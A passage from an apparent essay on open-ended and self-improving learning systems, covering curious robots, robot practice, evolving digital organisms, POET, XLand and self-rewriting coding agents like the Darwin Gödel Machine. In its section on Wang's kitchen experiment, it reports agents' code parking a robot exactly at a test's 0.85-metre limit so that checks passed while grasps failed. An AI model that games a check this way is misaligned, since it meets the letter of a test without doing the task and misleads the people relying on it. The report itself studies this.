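
Each average covers 26 predictions, which smooths out luck. Suppose a robot can do three things:

| Activity | Average error before | Average error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Biting a toy | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Watching people walk past | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for surprise would watch the people forever, because its prediction error is largest there. If it were rewarded for progress, meaning a drop in that error, watching them would earn it nothing, so it would bite the toy instead. Once its error at biting stopped falling, at 0.05 for example, biting would earn nothing either, and the robot would look for something else to learn.

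The robot also has to measure its progress by comparing errors from similar situations. If it turned from the people to the wall, its error would drop from 0.50 to 0.01, and a formula that just subtracted one error from the other would give it a reward of 0.49 even though it had learned nothing. So the system sorts situations into regions and measures progress separately in each. It starts with a single region and splits a region in two whenever the robot has gathered enough experience there.

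### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues tested this on an AIBO, Sony's robot dog. They put it on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and another to hit. The robot couldn't walk, but it had three ready-made movements: turning its head, hitting with a front leg, and crouching to bite. Five numbers controlled their direction, strength and depth. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. About once a second, the robot chose an action and tried to predict those three readings.

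In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the robot concentrated on different activities in this order:

1. It acted at random and rarely touched anything.
2. It only looked around.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It hit out without looking at the toy it could hit.
5. It looked around one of the toys, which went in and out of view.
6. It bit the toy it could bite, often successfully.
7. It hit the toy it could hit, often successfully.

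Each run took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. Every simulated robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and 78% had a period of repeatedly hitting the right one. Only 34% showed the full pattern of looking first, then biting and hitting with poor aim, then biting and hitting with good aim. In a separate simulation where part of the surroundings was unpredictable, a curious robot learned the useful part about 2.6 times as fast as one that acted at random.

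*The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, describes a robot that usually took up looking first, then biting, then hitting. The researchers wrote that this sequence appears "without being manually constructed", but people did shape it. By their count, looking involves setting two numbers, biting three and hitting four. If the robot's builders had given biting more numbers than hitting, it might well have taken up hitting before biting.

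Oudeyer and Kaplan then added sound. A second AIBO acted as an adult and imitated any noise the young robot made while looking at it. Over about half a day, the young robot first tried its movements on the wrong things, such as trying to bite the adult. Next it learned which toy to bite and which to hit. Finally it concentrated on making sounds at the adult and listening to the replies, although it got no specific reward for communicating.

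The researchers acknowledged that they had designed the robot's body and surroundings to make communication special, in that a sound could only set off a reply. They called the result a primitive form of vocal interaction, not language.

Development ended with the sounds, partly because an activity stops producing reward once the robot can predict it. This robot had only seven numbers to send to its motors and speaker and five readings to predict. It could not add a new movement, combine two movements into a larger one, or set itself a goal such as getting hold of the toy. Oudeyer and colleagues said it was an open question whether that kind of organisation could arise without explicit programming. The reward specified no task, so the robot could choose what to practise, but only from a few options that people had set.

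### Practice on real robots

Newer robots begin with far more knowledge and usually practise what people tell them to. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, describe work at Google DeepMind that started from a model pretrained on images and text from the web. The researchers trained it on recordings of people operating robots, so that it could copy a person's next move and also estimate how many steps remained until the goal. The robot then practised with this reward:

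reward = estimated steps left before the action − estimated steps left after it

If the estimate falls from 40 steps to 37, the robot earns 3 points. If the robot knocks the block away and the estimate rises from 40 to 50, it loses 10. An estimate close to zero counts as success. Researchers don't have to write a new formula for each task, unlike those who taught robots to catch.

Robots on three or four tables practised pushing one block to another for about 20 hours, and their success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%. One person watched all the tables, put back blocks that had fallen off, and reset any table where the blocks hadn't been shuffled for five minutes. In simulation, using 10% more robot time for practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many human demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

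The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which the robot's training recordings did not include. A banana tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. After about eight hours on two tables, the success rate had risen from about 63% to 85%, and the robot had learned to push at the middle or the tips. People chose this new skill for the robot, and it was similar to the old one.

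Much of the robot's ability to judge its own attempts came from pretraining. When Ghasemipour and colleagues used a scoring model that had not been pretrained, practice in simulation gave little improvement unless the robot had many demonstrations. They also froze the scoring model during practice, so the robot improved at pushing without improving its ability to judge its attempts.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the company Physical Intelligence, tried longer household and factory jobs in *π∗0.6*. They started with a model they had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. For each job they added more demonstrations, then let the robot try. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

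The researchers used these attempts to train a second network to predict how long the robot would take to succeed. They then used the predictions to label each action good or bad, depending on whether the action improved the robot's prospects enough. The robot trained on all the actions and their labels, and afterwards ran with the label set to "good".

With practice, the robot more than doubled how many espressos it made and how much mixed laundry it folded per hour. Failures at both tasks fell by about half. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight.

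Amin and colleagues also followed two jobs over two rounds of practice:

- **T-shirts and shorts:** with 300 attempts on four robots in each round and no human corrections, the number folded per hour rose by 50%.
- **Cardboard boxes:** each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert ready to step in. Output per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second.

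They counted attempts instead of hours. If every attempt ran to the time limit used in testing, 300 shirts would take about 17 hours of robot time and 960 boxes would take about 160 hours.

After each round, the researchers retrained from the original pretrained model instead of the latest one, because this kept the robot's behaviour from drifting. Only the collection of attempts grew from round to round, so a rising score doesn't mean that the robot was getting better at learning. Amin and colleagues say their system isn't fully autonomous, because people label the attempts, intervene and reset the scene.

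Other projects have removed some of this work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes MEDAL++, a robot that learns to undo each task as well as do it, so that it can reset its own scene. In AutoRT, another project, pretrained models propose varied instructions for a fleet of robots. The survey lists safety, changing conditions and the cost of hardware as remaining obstacles.

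### 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen

A robot can also improve through changes to its code. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, built a system in which AI agents wrote all of a simulated robot's skills, and let it run for several weeks. The main task was to take mustard and mayonnaise from a kitchen counter and put them on the top shelf of a fridge, after moving anything already there to another shelf. This takes about fifteen steps, and the jars start out of view.

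Three agents did the work, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, from round 76, on GPT-6 Astra. One wrote the overall program for a task. Another, the improver, studied the robot's failures, including camera pictures of them, and rewrote the robot's skills. A third found and installed outside models, for example to recognise objects or plan movements. People could change only the harness, the surrounding program that contained the tests and gave the agents their instructions, memory and description of the robot.

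A new piece of code had to pass several tests before the robot used it:

1. The system replayed the recorded failure with the new code in place.
2. It ran the old and new code side by side in fresh scenes, and on another task that the improver never saw.
3. In later rounds, it also checked recorded failures that the improver hadn't seen, and other skills that the change might break.

Wang calls the unseen task "held-out", but the system used it to decide which changes to keep. Results on it are therefore weaker evidence than results on a strictly held-out task, which would play no part in that decision.

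The improver made 847 attempts, and 57 changes passed testing. The robot still failed the fridge task in all 486 completed runs. It also failed a simpler task, moving an item to a cabinet, all 256 times. It got an item into the sink in 14 of 230 runs, but in nine of those an earlier step had failed. Typically, the robot had let go in the wrong place and the item happened to fall in. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite the experiment as a case where changes passed tests but the robot did not achieve the goal.

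### What the agents managed

In the best result, which came early, the agents developed a skill for looking around without being told that the robot needed to search. At first the robot picked out objects that looked like the jars with high confidence, and the improver kept adjusting how it ranked them. After people corrected the harness to report that the jars weren't visible from any camera, the improver changed its approach. It requested a model for choosing where to look from, found a bug in the one it received, and turned the repaired version into the skill.

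By round 16 the robot searched when it couldn't see its target, and Wang reports that failures of this kind disappeared. But the round-by-round record still lists out-of-view targets as a problem in rounds 17 and 19, and one of the sink runs in the final round failed for that reason. Even so, the agents had identified a missing ability and added it, which none of the catching robots could do.

### Why the changes didn't add up

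The most persistent obstacle was the phrase "the top shelf", because the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. The improver tried to make up for this with geometry, and the skill grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts at one version of the problem, its code always fixed one of two recorded scenes but never the other.

Wang then tried a model that interprets pictures and language together. It found the top shelf in all four pictures he gave it, in about a second each. The improver was also a model of this kind and could probably have pointed to the right shelf, but it could pass information to the robot only as code. Late in the run, after a person suggested it, the agents installed some models that could handle phrases like "top shelf", but no skill called them, so the robot never used them.

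The length of the task made matters worse. A fifteen-step task succeeds only if every step does, so

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × ... × p₁₅

where each p is the chance that a step works once the robot has reached it. In the second half of the experiment, the robot failed the first step in 57% of its fridge runs and got through five steps in only 0.9%. A perfect fix to step six would therefore have made a difference in fewer than one run in a hundred, and nine more steps would still have followed. The robot also rarely reached the later steps, so the improver had few failures there to learn from. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception, which comes first. In round 118 the agents did improve the robot's grip, and the gain held up in fresh scenes, but none of the next 60 runs succeeded.

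### Stopping on the line

The tests were often wrong. The harness counted the robot as parked close enough to reach an object if the object was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The agent's code ended up parking the robot right at that limit. In 276 recorded successes, the distance was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, and the arm then couldn't reach the object to grasp it. The agents had met the target without breaking any rule, but people had set the limit too high.

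The harness also left out the lift in the robot's torso, which the robot needed to reach the top shelf, and the improver reported 34 times that it lacked a description of the robot's moving parts. Moser and colleagues proved that a test must sometimes accept a bad change or reject a good one, and Wang's tests probably did both. Between rounds 40 and 65, they accepted 22 changes that made no difference in fresh scenes. Over the whole run, they rejected 119 changes that had fixed at least one recorded failure. When the system repeated comparisons in which the old and new code had given different results, nearly half of the differences didn't reappear.

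The system's memory also wrongly recorded many requests for new models as failed attempts when nobody had acted on them, and the improver then did not repeat them. Small changes in the wording of its instructions could have large effects. In rounds 93 and 94, the improver produced no new code in eight attempts. After people rewrote one paragraph of its instructions, it produced code in 11 of 12 attempts.

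People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for each of the agents' accepted changes. In several cases, the improver had already identified the fault when explaining why it wouldn't change a skill. Wang suggests letting agents repair the harness too, with its own tests, but he hasn't tried it.

### Was the agent the problem?

Wang concludes that the agents were rarely what limited progress. He argues that a change helps only if the agent gets a correct description of the failure, the agent can fix it, and the test can show whether the fix worked. Software usually meets these conditions, because a failed test points to the fault and takes almost no effort to repeat, but a simulated kitchen did not meet them. The search skill supports his view, since the agents solved that problem soon after people corrected the description.

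The evidence for the wider conclusion is weaker. The experiment was a single run in one kitchen layout, and the models, tests and harness all changed during it. Wang says he can't tell whether a different agent or more computing would have succeeded. He cites ENPIRE as one of the systems that have done better, with coding agents bringing real robots to near-perfect success on some delicate tasks. Its designers built automatic resetting and checking into it, which fits his explanation but doesn't prove it.

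*JustRUA* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a similar limit. A coding agent studied demonstrations and wrote four skills for a robot: grasp, transport, place and push. It then revised them over five rounds without human editing. Many of the revisions were sensible, such as stopping a movement early so the robot could check the result. The final skills scored slightly higher on the tasks the agent had practised, but did no better than the default system on the separate evaluation tasks.

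### Who still prepares the practice

| | Who chose what to practise | What judged the result | People's work during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oudeyer and colleagues | The robot, from a fixed set of movements | Learning progress | None described |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | People | A model trained on human demonstrations | Resets |
| Amin and colleagues | People | People's labels | Labels, corrections and resets |
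| Wang | People chose the tasks, the system chose which failures to fix | Tests that people wrote | 113 repairs to the harness |

Each of these robots needed less of some kind of preparation than the robots that learned to catch, but the kind varied. The AIBO didn't need to be given a task, but it started with so little that it soon ran out of things to learn. The robots that folded laundry and pushed bananas learned much more useful skills, but they started with a great deal of human knowledge, and people chose their tasks.

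None of these results shows that practice made a robot better at learning the next thing. To test this with the banana, researchers would need to compare the robot with one that had learned from the same demonstrations but never practised with blocks.

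## Simulated worlds that keep producing new tasks

The recharging robot needed ten days of real driving, but simulated trials can run much faster. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. The learning program, or agent, could practise for 100 million steps in about 30 minutes, which would take 154 days at normal speed.

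Simulation therefore tests the claim about undesigned intelligence more directly than robots can. If slow physical trials were the main limit on learning, an agent in a fast simulated world should keep improving for as long as the computer runs. But someone has to build that world, and the agent can learn only what it allows.

### Parasites that nobody planned

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built without a fitness function. It is full of small programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. The copying sometimes went wrong, and when the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs to make room. Selection happened only because programs that left more copies became more common.

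Parasites soon appeared. A Tierran program finds its own parts by searching for short patterns, such as one that marks its end and another that marks its copying routine. In one program, a single-bit change in instruction 42 turned the copying-routine marker into an end marker, so the program measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those 45 into its offspring. The offspring had no copying routine, but when it searched for one, it found a neighbour's and ran that.

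Other programs then evolved resistance to this parasite, and a new parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" then evolved that took over a parasite's processor, used it to copy themselves, and drove the parasites to extinction. Some descendants of the hyper-parasites could reproduce only next to similar programs, and other programs evolved to exploit that cooperation. The first parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions, and Ray's laptop ran 12 million instructions an hour.

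Tierra is good evidence that surprising behaviour can evolve with little computation and without a score. But Ray put a lot of design into the environment. Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, so he invented a language of only 32 instructions that tolerates errors better. Its programs find code by searching for a pattern of instructions, an idea he took from the way protein molecules recognise each other by shape.

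### Rewards for the simpler steps

Avida, a later system, adds rewards for particular calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how a complicated ability evolves. Their hardest calculation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 zeros and ones and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The shortest program they could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times as fast, which let it reproduce sooner. Each of eight simpler calculations multiplied a program's speed by 2 to 16.

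Of 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it, even though these populations tried about 75% more programs on average than the first 50. This is the bootstrapping problem again, because a program halfway to EQU earned no more reward than one that had made no progress.

No single step was essential. When the researchers removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler calculations, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. A harmful mutation could also lead to EQU. In one population, a mutation destroyed a simpler ability and cut the program's fitness by more than half. An engineer who kept only improvements would have discarded that program, but the next mutation produced EQU and wouldn't have worked without the first.

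Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good answer in biology, but people wrote the list of rewarded steps, which matters for a machine that is supposed to develop without design.

### Did the novelty last?

Ray ran Tierra for up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, and his *Macro-Evolution* (1995) describes long quiet periods broken by sudden change. Programs 80-odd instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another million or two, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. The common sizes kept changing after that but stayed roughly within that range.

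Longer programs aren't necessarily more complex. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, estimated complexity by counting the positions in a program where changing the instruction could alter how it interacts with other programs. The rest is padding. These are four of the 26 types he analysed from a run of 6 billion instructions:

| Appeared after | Length in instructions | Positions that mattered |
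|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 62 |
| 55 million instructions | 150 | 53 |
| 359 million | 236 | 48 |
| 3,321 million | 397 | 28 |

The programs grew without becoming more complex. Standish thought that Tierra and Avida both "ultimately peter out" because evolution uses up the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. He added that 6 billion instructions isn't an especially long run, and that real complexity might take longer to build up.

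Researchers also wanted a measure that would work for any evolving system. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) gave each type of organism a counter that rose by one for every time step the type survived. If three types have survived for 100, 40 and 10 steps, the total activity is 150. The total alone doesn't show whether new types are appearing, because it would still rise by three at every step if those three types survived forever and nothing new appeared.

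The researchers therefore also tracked how many types existed and how much activity came from new ones. To rule out luck, they ran a "shadow" population that had a birth or death whenever the real one did, but in which the organism that reproduced or died was picked at random. Types that last longer than they would in the shadow are probably well adapted. By these measures, adaptive activity kept growing in the fossil record but was limited in Echo, an artificial world whose inhabitants fight, trade and mate. Fossils have no shadow population, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family of species that left fossils had been successful.

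De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the test in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*. They ran a world of simulated predators 20 times, for 2 million steps each. Total activity seemed to keep growing in eight runs, but after they subtracted the activity of a shadow population, no run passed, and new adaptive activity was zero most of the time. They judged the curves by eye. They also counted genes, and counting whole species might give a different result.

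An artificial world called Geb passed an earlier version of the test. Its creator, Channon, responded by looking for weaknesses in the test and reported two. That seems the right reaction, because passing shows that new adaptations keep arriving but doesn't show that they amount to anything like intelligence.

A flattening curve can also mislead, because more computing may still bring progress. In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues evolved ten Avida populations for 200,000 generations, rewarding them for 77 logic functions. Fitness seemed to be approaching a ceiling in all ten. The researchers then continued each population ten times for another 200,000 generations, and 17 of the 100 continuations rose above the predicted ceiling. The other 83 stayed below it, however, and all 100 were still rewarded for the same 77 functions.

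### An opponent that improves

In self-play, the learner's opponent is a copy of itself, so the task gets harder as the learner improves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses those suggestions to look several moves ahead, which usually finds a better move than the network would alone.
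3. The program plays both sides of a game like this.
4. A learning rule adjusts the network to agree more closely with the search's moves and the final result.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

A player also learns more from an even match. Leaving draws aside, the result of a game between equals carries one bit of information. If a beginner has a 1% chance of beating a champion, the result carries only 0.08 bits on average, because the champion was almost certain to win. Self-play keeps the match close to even without a teacher choosing opponents.

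The rules of the game determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move, and who has won. AlphaZero therefore had a perfect simulator and a perfect scoring rule before it played its first game. It learned without records of human games, which makes it one of the clearest cases of learning replacing hand-written knowledge.

AlphaZero improved only within each game. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each. A stronger opponent makes chess harder but doesn't introduce tasks outside chess.

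### Inventing obstacle courses

Getting past this limit requires changing the world as well as the opponent. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. The first course is flat, and later ones can have stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

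Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. POET repeats four operations:

1. **Mutation:** once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can make altered copies of the course, for example with higher stumps or wider gaps.
2. **Filtering:** POET tries out a walker on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
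3. **Practice:** an evolutionary method tests 512 slightly different versions of each network and shifts the network towards the ones that scored best.
4. **Transfer:** POET regularly tries walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

Transfer can help a walker overcome a bad habit. In one run, the walker on a flat course shuffled along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course. After further practice there, it scored 349 points, while the crouching walker scored 309 with the same amount of training. With transfer switched off, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

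POET also solved courses that the same training method couldn't solve directly. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because falling lowered their score more than standing still did.

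The researchers also tried starting with flat ground and raising the difficulty step by step towards a course that POET had solved. This often worked for the easier targets but failed for the harder ones. In POET, the useful lessons sometimes came from a different branch, as the crouching walker's did, and nobody could have known in advance which branch to try.

This comparison favours POET in two ways. The targets were all courses that POET had already solved, and no one can tell POET to solve a particular course. The walkers taught step by step also got only as much training as the line of courses leading to the target, while POET trained walkers on up to 20 courses at once. Even so, the direct attempts failed so badly that luck in choosing targets can't easily explain the whole difference.

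### When the obstacles ran out

The original POET could vary only a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps, and each number had a maximum. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) let a second kind of neural network draw the ground instead. This network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. As it evolves more parts, it can draw more intricate landscapes, so the researchers no longer had to list the types of obstacle.

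The researchers also needed a new way to tell whether a landscape was really different, so they ranked all the walkers by how well each did on it. For example, a walker that holds one leg up wastes energy on flat ground and may come last there, but it may come first among high stumps. If a new landscape puts the walkers in a different order, it probably requires a different skill. This measure uses no information about stumps or gaps, so it could work in other kinds of world.

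To measure progress, the researchers counted new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any of the walkers so far, and that POET later solved. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, while the enhanced version's was still rising at 60,000. Its growth slowed a little after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to learn. A 60,000-round run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

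More computing helped as long as there were new courses to find. Once the original version ran out of obstacles, further rounds added almost nothing, and progress resumed only because people had designed a way to generate more varied terrain. The researchers expected the enhanced version to run out too, since a walker with a fixed body can cross only so many kinds of terrain. They attributed this limit to the simulated world and called the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". Even if they are right, someone would still have to supply an unbounded world for progress to continue indefinitely.

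POET's walkers didn't become more general either. They tended to specialise in particular landscapes, and none could cross all of them.

### One agent for many games

XLand's designers wanted one agent that could play many games. They built the games from a small set of parts. Objects come in four shapes and three colours, which makes 12 kinds. Players can be near, on, holding or able to see things. "Hold one kind of object while near another kind" gives 12 × 11 = 132 goals. Letting a player satisfy either of two such goals gives another 8,646. XLand also varies the landscape, the starting positions and the other players. Hide and seek needs only two goals, "see the opponent" and "don't let the opponent see you".

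Each agent saw the world from its own position and received a description of its goal. At each step it earned a reward of 1 if the goal was met and 0 if not. Training on a fixed mix of tasks didn't work well, so the system kept changing the mix to suit what the agents could currently do. New generations of agents began by imitating earlier ones, then kept learning.

The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. It scored at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played. An agent can score some reward without doing a task well, and Stooke and colleagues say the agent's behaviour was generally useful rather than the best for any one task. For instance, when it didn't know what to do, it often tried things out until it recognised that it had reached its goal.

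In a more informative test, the researchers gave the experienced agent 100 million steps of practice on a new task and compared it with an agent that started from scratch. The experienced agent often improved a lot, while the beginner often failed completely. The experiments with block-pushing robots lacked a comparison like this. The result is good evidence that varied practice can make later learning easier, at least in a world with the same controls, objects and physics.

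DeepMind's next agent, AdA, adapted much faster. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA and human players each had several tries at 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not seen in training. Both improved from one try to the next, and on most tasks AdA's score rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially over the first few tries.

AdA did this by remembering its earlier attempts, without adjusting its network further. Training had therefore produced a way of learning new tasks, which is a step towards replacing the hand-made learning rule. But people still wrote the rule that trained AdA. All the tasks also took place in DeepMind's simulated world, so the results are little evidence of whether AdA could learn to read or to repair a bicycle.

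### Language models as inventors and judges

Most tasks in a larger task space are pointless. A household robot could learn to move a cup one centimetre to the left, then two centimetres, then three. Each task is new and learnable, so a reward for learning progress could keep the robot practising such tasks for years. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model to pick out the learnable tasks that are also interesting. Agents trained this way did better than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

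This partly answers the question Clune left open, of how to choose worthwhile surroundings. Because the language model was trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting, researchers no longer have to write a formula for interestingness, but human knowledge still guides the choice. The model might also undervalue an important task that nobody has written about. Useful steps can be hard to recognize in advance, as in Avida, where the step before EQU looked disastrous.

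Language models can also write new environments as program code, as in *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), so tasks are no longer limited to a list of stumps and gaps. In principle, code can describe any task that a computer can simulate.

More recent systems aim new tasks at a learner's weaknesses. *TRACE* (2026) gives a language model a description of a skill that a second model lacks, with examples of the second model's failures and of correct behaviour. The language model then writes an environment for practising the skill, including the rewards. People specify the form of every environment, including how it starts, what the learner sees, which actions are allowed and when it ends. *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to simulated buildings. It argues that generating scenes without regard to the agent's performance wastes effort on uninformative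 ones.

The largest collection is *EnvDreamer*. Swain, Han and Torralba (2026) used language and image models to generate 3D worlds in a commercial game engine, and released 20,000 that had passed automatic checks, each with tasks for an agent. Agents trained in such worlds, without people supervising the tasks, got competitive results on several standard tests of navigation and of rearranging and handling objects. These agents had a wider range of skills than POET's walkers, and the tests came from outside the generator.

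A model can also learn to act as the simulator, so nobody has to program the objects or the physics. Google DeepMind's Genie, for example, learned from videos to predict how a scene changes after each action, so it can turn a single picture into a place that an agent can explore. But an agent that trains in such a world will also learn the model's mistakes, as the catching robots did with their simulator's bounces.

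Language models have made the space of possible tasks far larger than XLand's, but it isn't yet known whether the supply of worthwhile tasks is endless. EnvDreamer's 20,000 worlds are a fixed set, and good results from training on them don't show whether another 20,000 would teach an agent anything new. Counting the new, solvable tasks a generator produces, as in *Enhanced POET*, would be a useful way to find out. If the count levelled off while the computers kept running, the limit would be the language model's ability to invent tasks, and giving the agents more computing power wouldn't remove it.

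## Language-model programs that rewrite themselves

A language model that can write practice worlds for other programs can also write code for itself. It could change its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, or its harness, the program around the model. A harness is text, so a model can rewrite it in minutes, while changing the weights takes another round of training.

A better harness helps a model make fuller use of its abilities, but only new weights can improve the model itself. Most experiments so far have changed the harness, because that's much cheaper than changing the weights.

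### An improver that works on its own code

In an early example, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how good its solutions to practice problems were, and used the best one in the next round.

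The main practice problem is to predict the labels of new strings of ten zeros and ones, given labeled examples. Each label shows whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even, but some of the example labels are wrong. The improver's average results on fresh examples rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. Some methods GPT-3.5 proposed, such as replacing random pieces of text, did little harm to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code.

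One improver developed on this problem also beat the original on five other problems. It scored 75% on a logic puzzle, against 21% for the original, but only 22% against 21% on a scheduling-like problem. Both improvers started from the same solutions, so this is some evidence that the later one was better at improving code. Zelikman and colleagues point out that it may not be better at improving itself. They also say their system falls short of full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changes.

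### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to develop, starts with a single coding agent. In the main experiment this was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. As *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes, the system then produced 80 new agents by repeating these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
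2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the task's hidden tests. It then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents try another 140.
5. Any new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

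The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working offspring)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no offspring gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This helps the system explore branches it has rarely built on. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, much as a harmful mutation in Avida led to EQU.

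On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from Python projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The score was higher, at 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot exercises that guided the search, probably because the system had selected agents that did well on them.

The useful changes were sensible but modest. Agents learned to view a few lines instead of a whole file, to replace an exact piece of text, and to try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. Some of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks and models. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model. But the agent that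 had evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini barely raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Polyglot, from 32.0% to 33.3%.

### How much came from a better improver?

The researchers also ran versions with one part changed. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 exercises that guided the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
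| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far can be a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every change is the most useful for judging recursion, because its improver never gets better. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a better improver. The other 11 points suggest that the edited agents had become better at editing. About 51% of the agents the full system produced could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change.

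But the two versions had unequal budgets for the same number of attempts. One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and $22,000, while a run with the fixed improver cost about $10,000. The researchers report that the fixed version's progress tapered off early, so more money might not have closed the gap, but they didn't test that.

The design also rests on the assumption that agents better at coding tasks will be better at rewriting themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. It proposes judging an agent by how well its descendants perform, which is a more direct measure of that potential.

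### Sharing discoveries between branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful tool found in one branch doesn't reach the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) changed this by choosing two parents at a time and giving each the other's code changes, task records and failures.

With the same number of agents, the sharing system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while a version built like the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and 68.3%. The best sharing agent on SWE-bench had eight of the nine tools the researchers identified as most useful, while the best agent without sharing had five.

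These comparisons are more informative than the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% over the whole run. Partway through, Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both systems, so some of that rise came from a stronger model that Anthropic had built. A full SWE-bench run cost about $13,000 for either system.

### Making the improver editable

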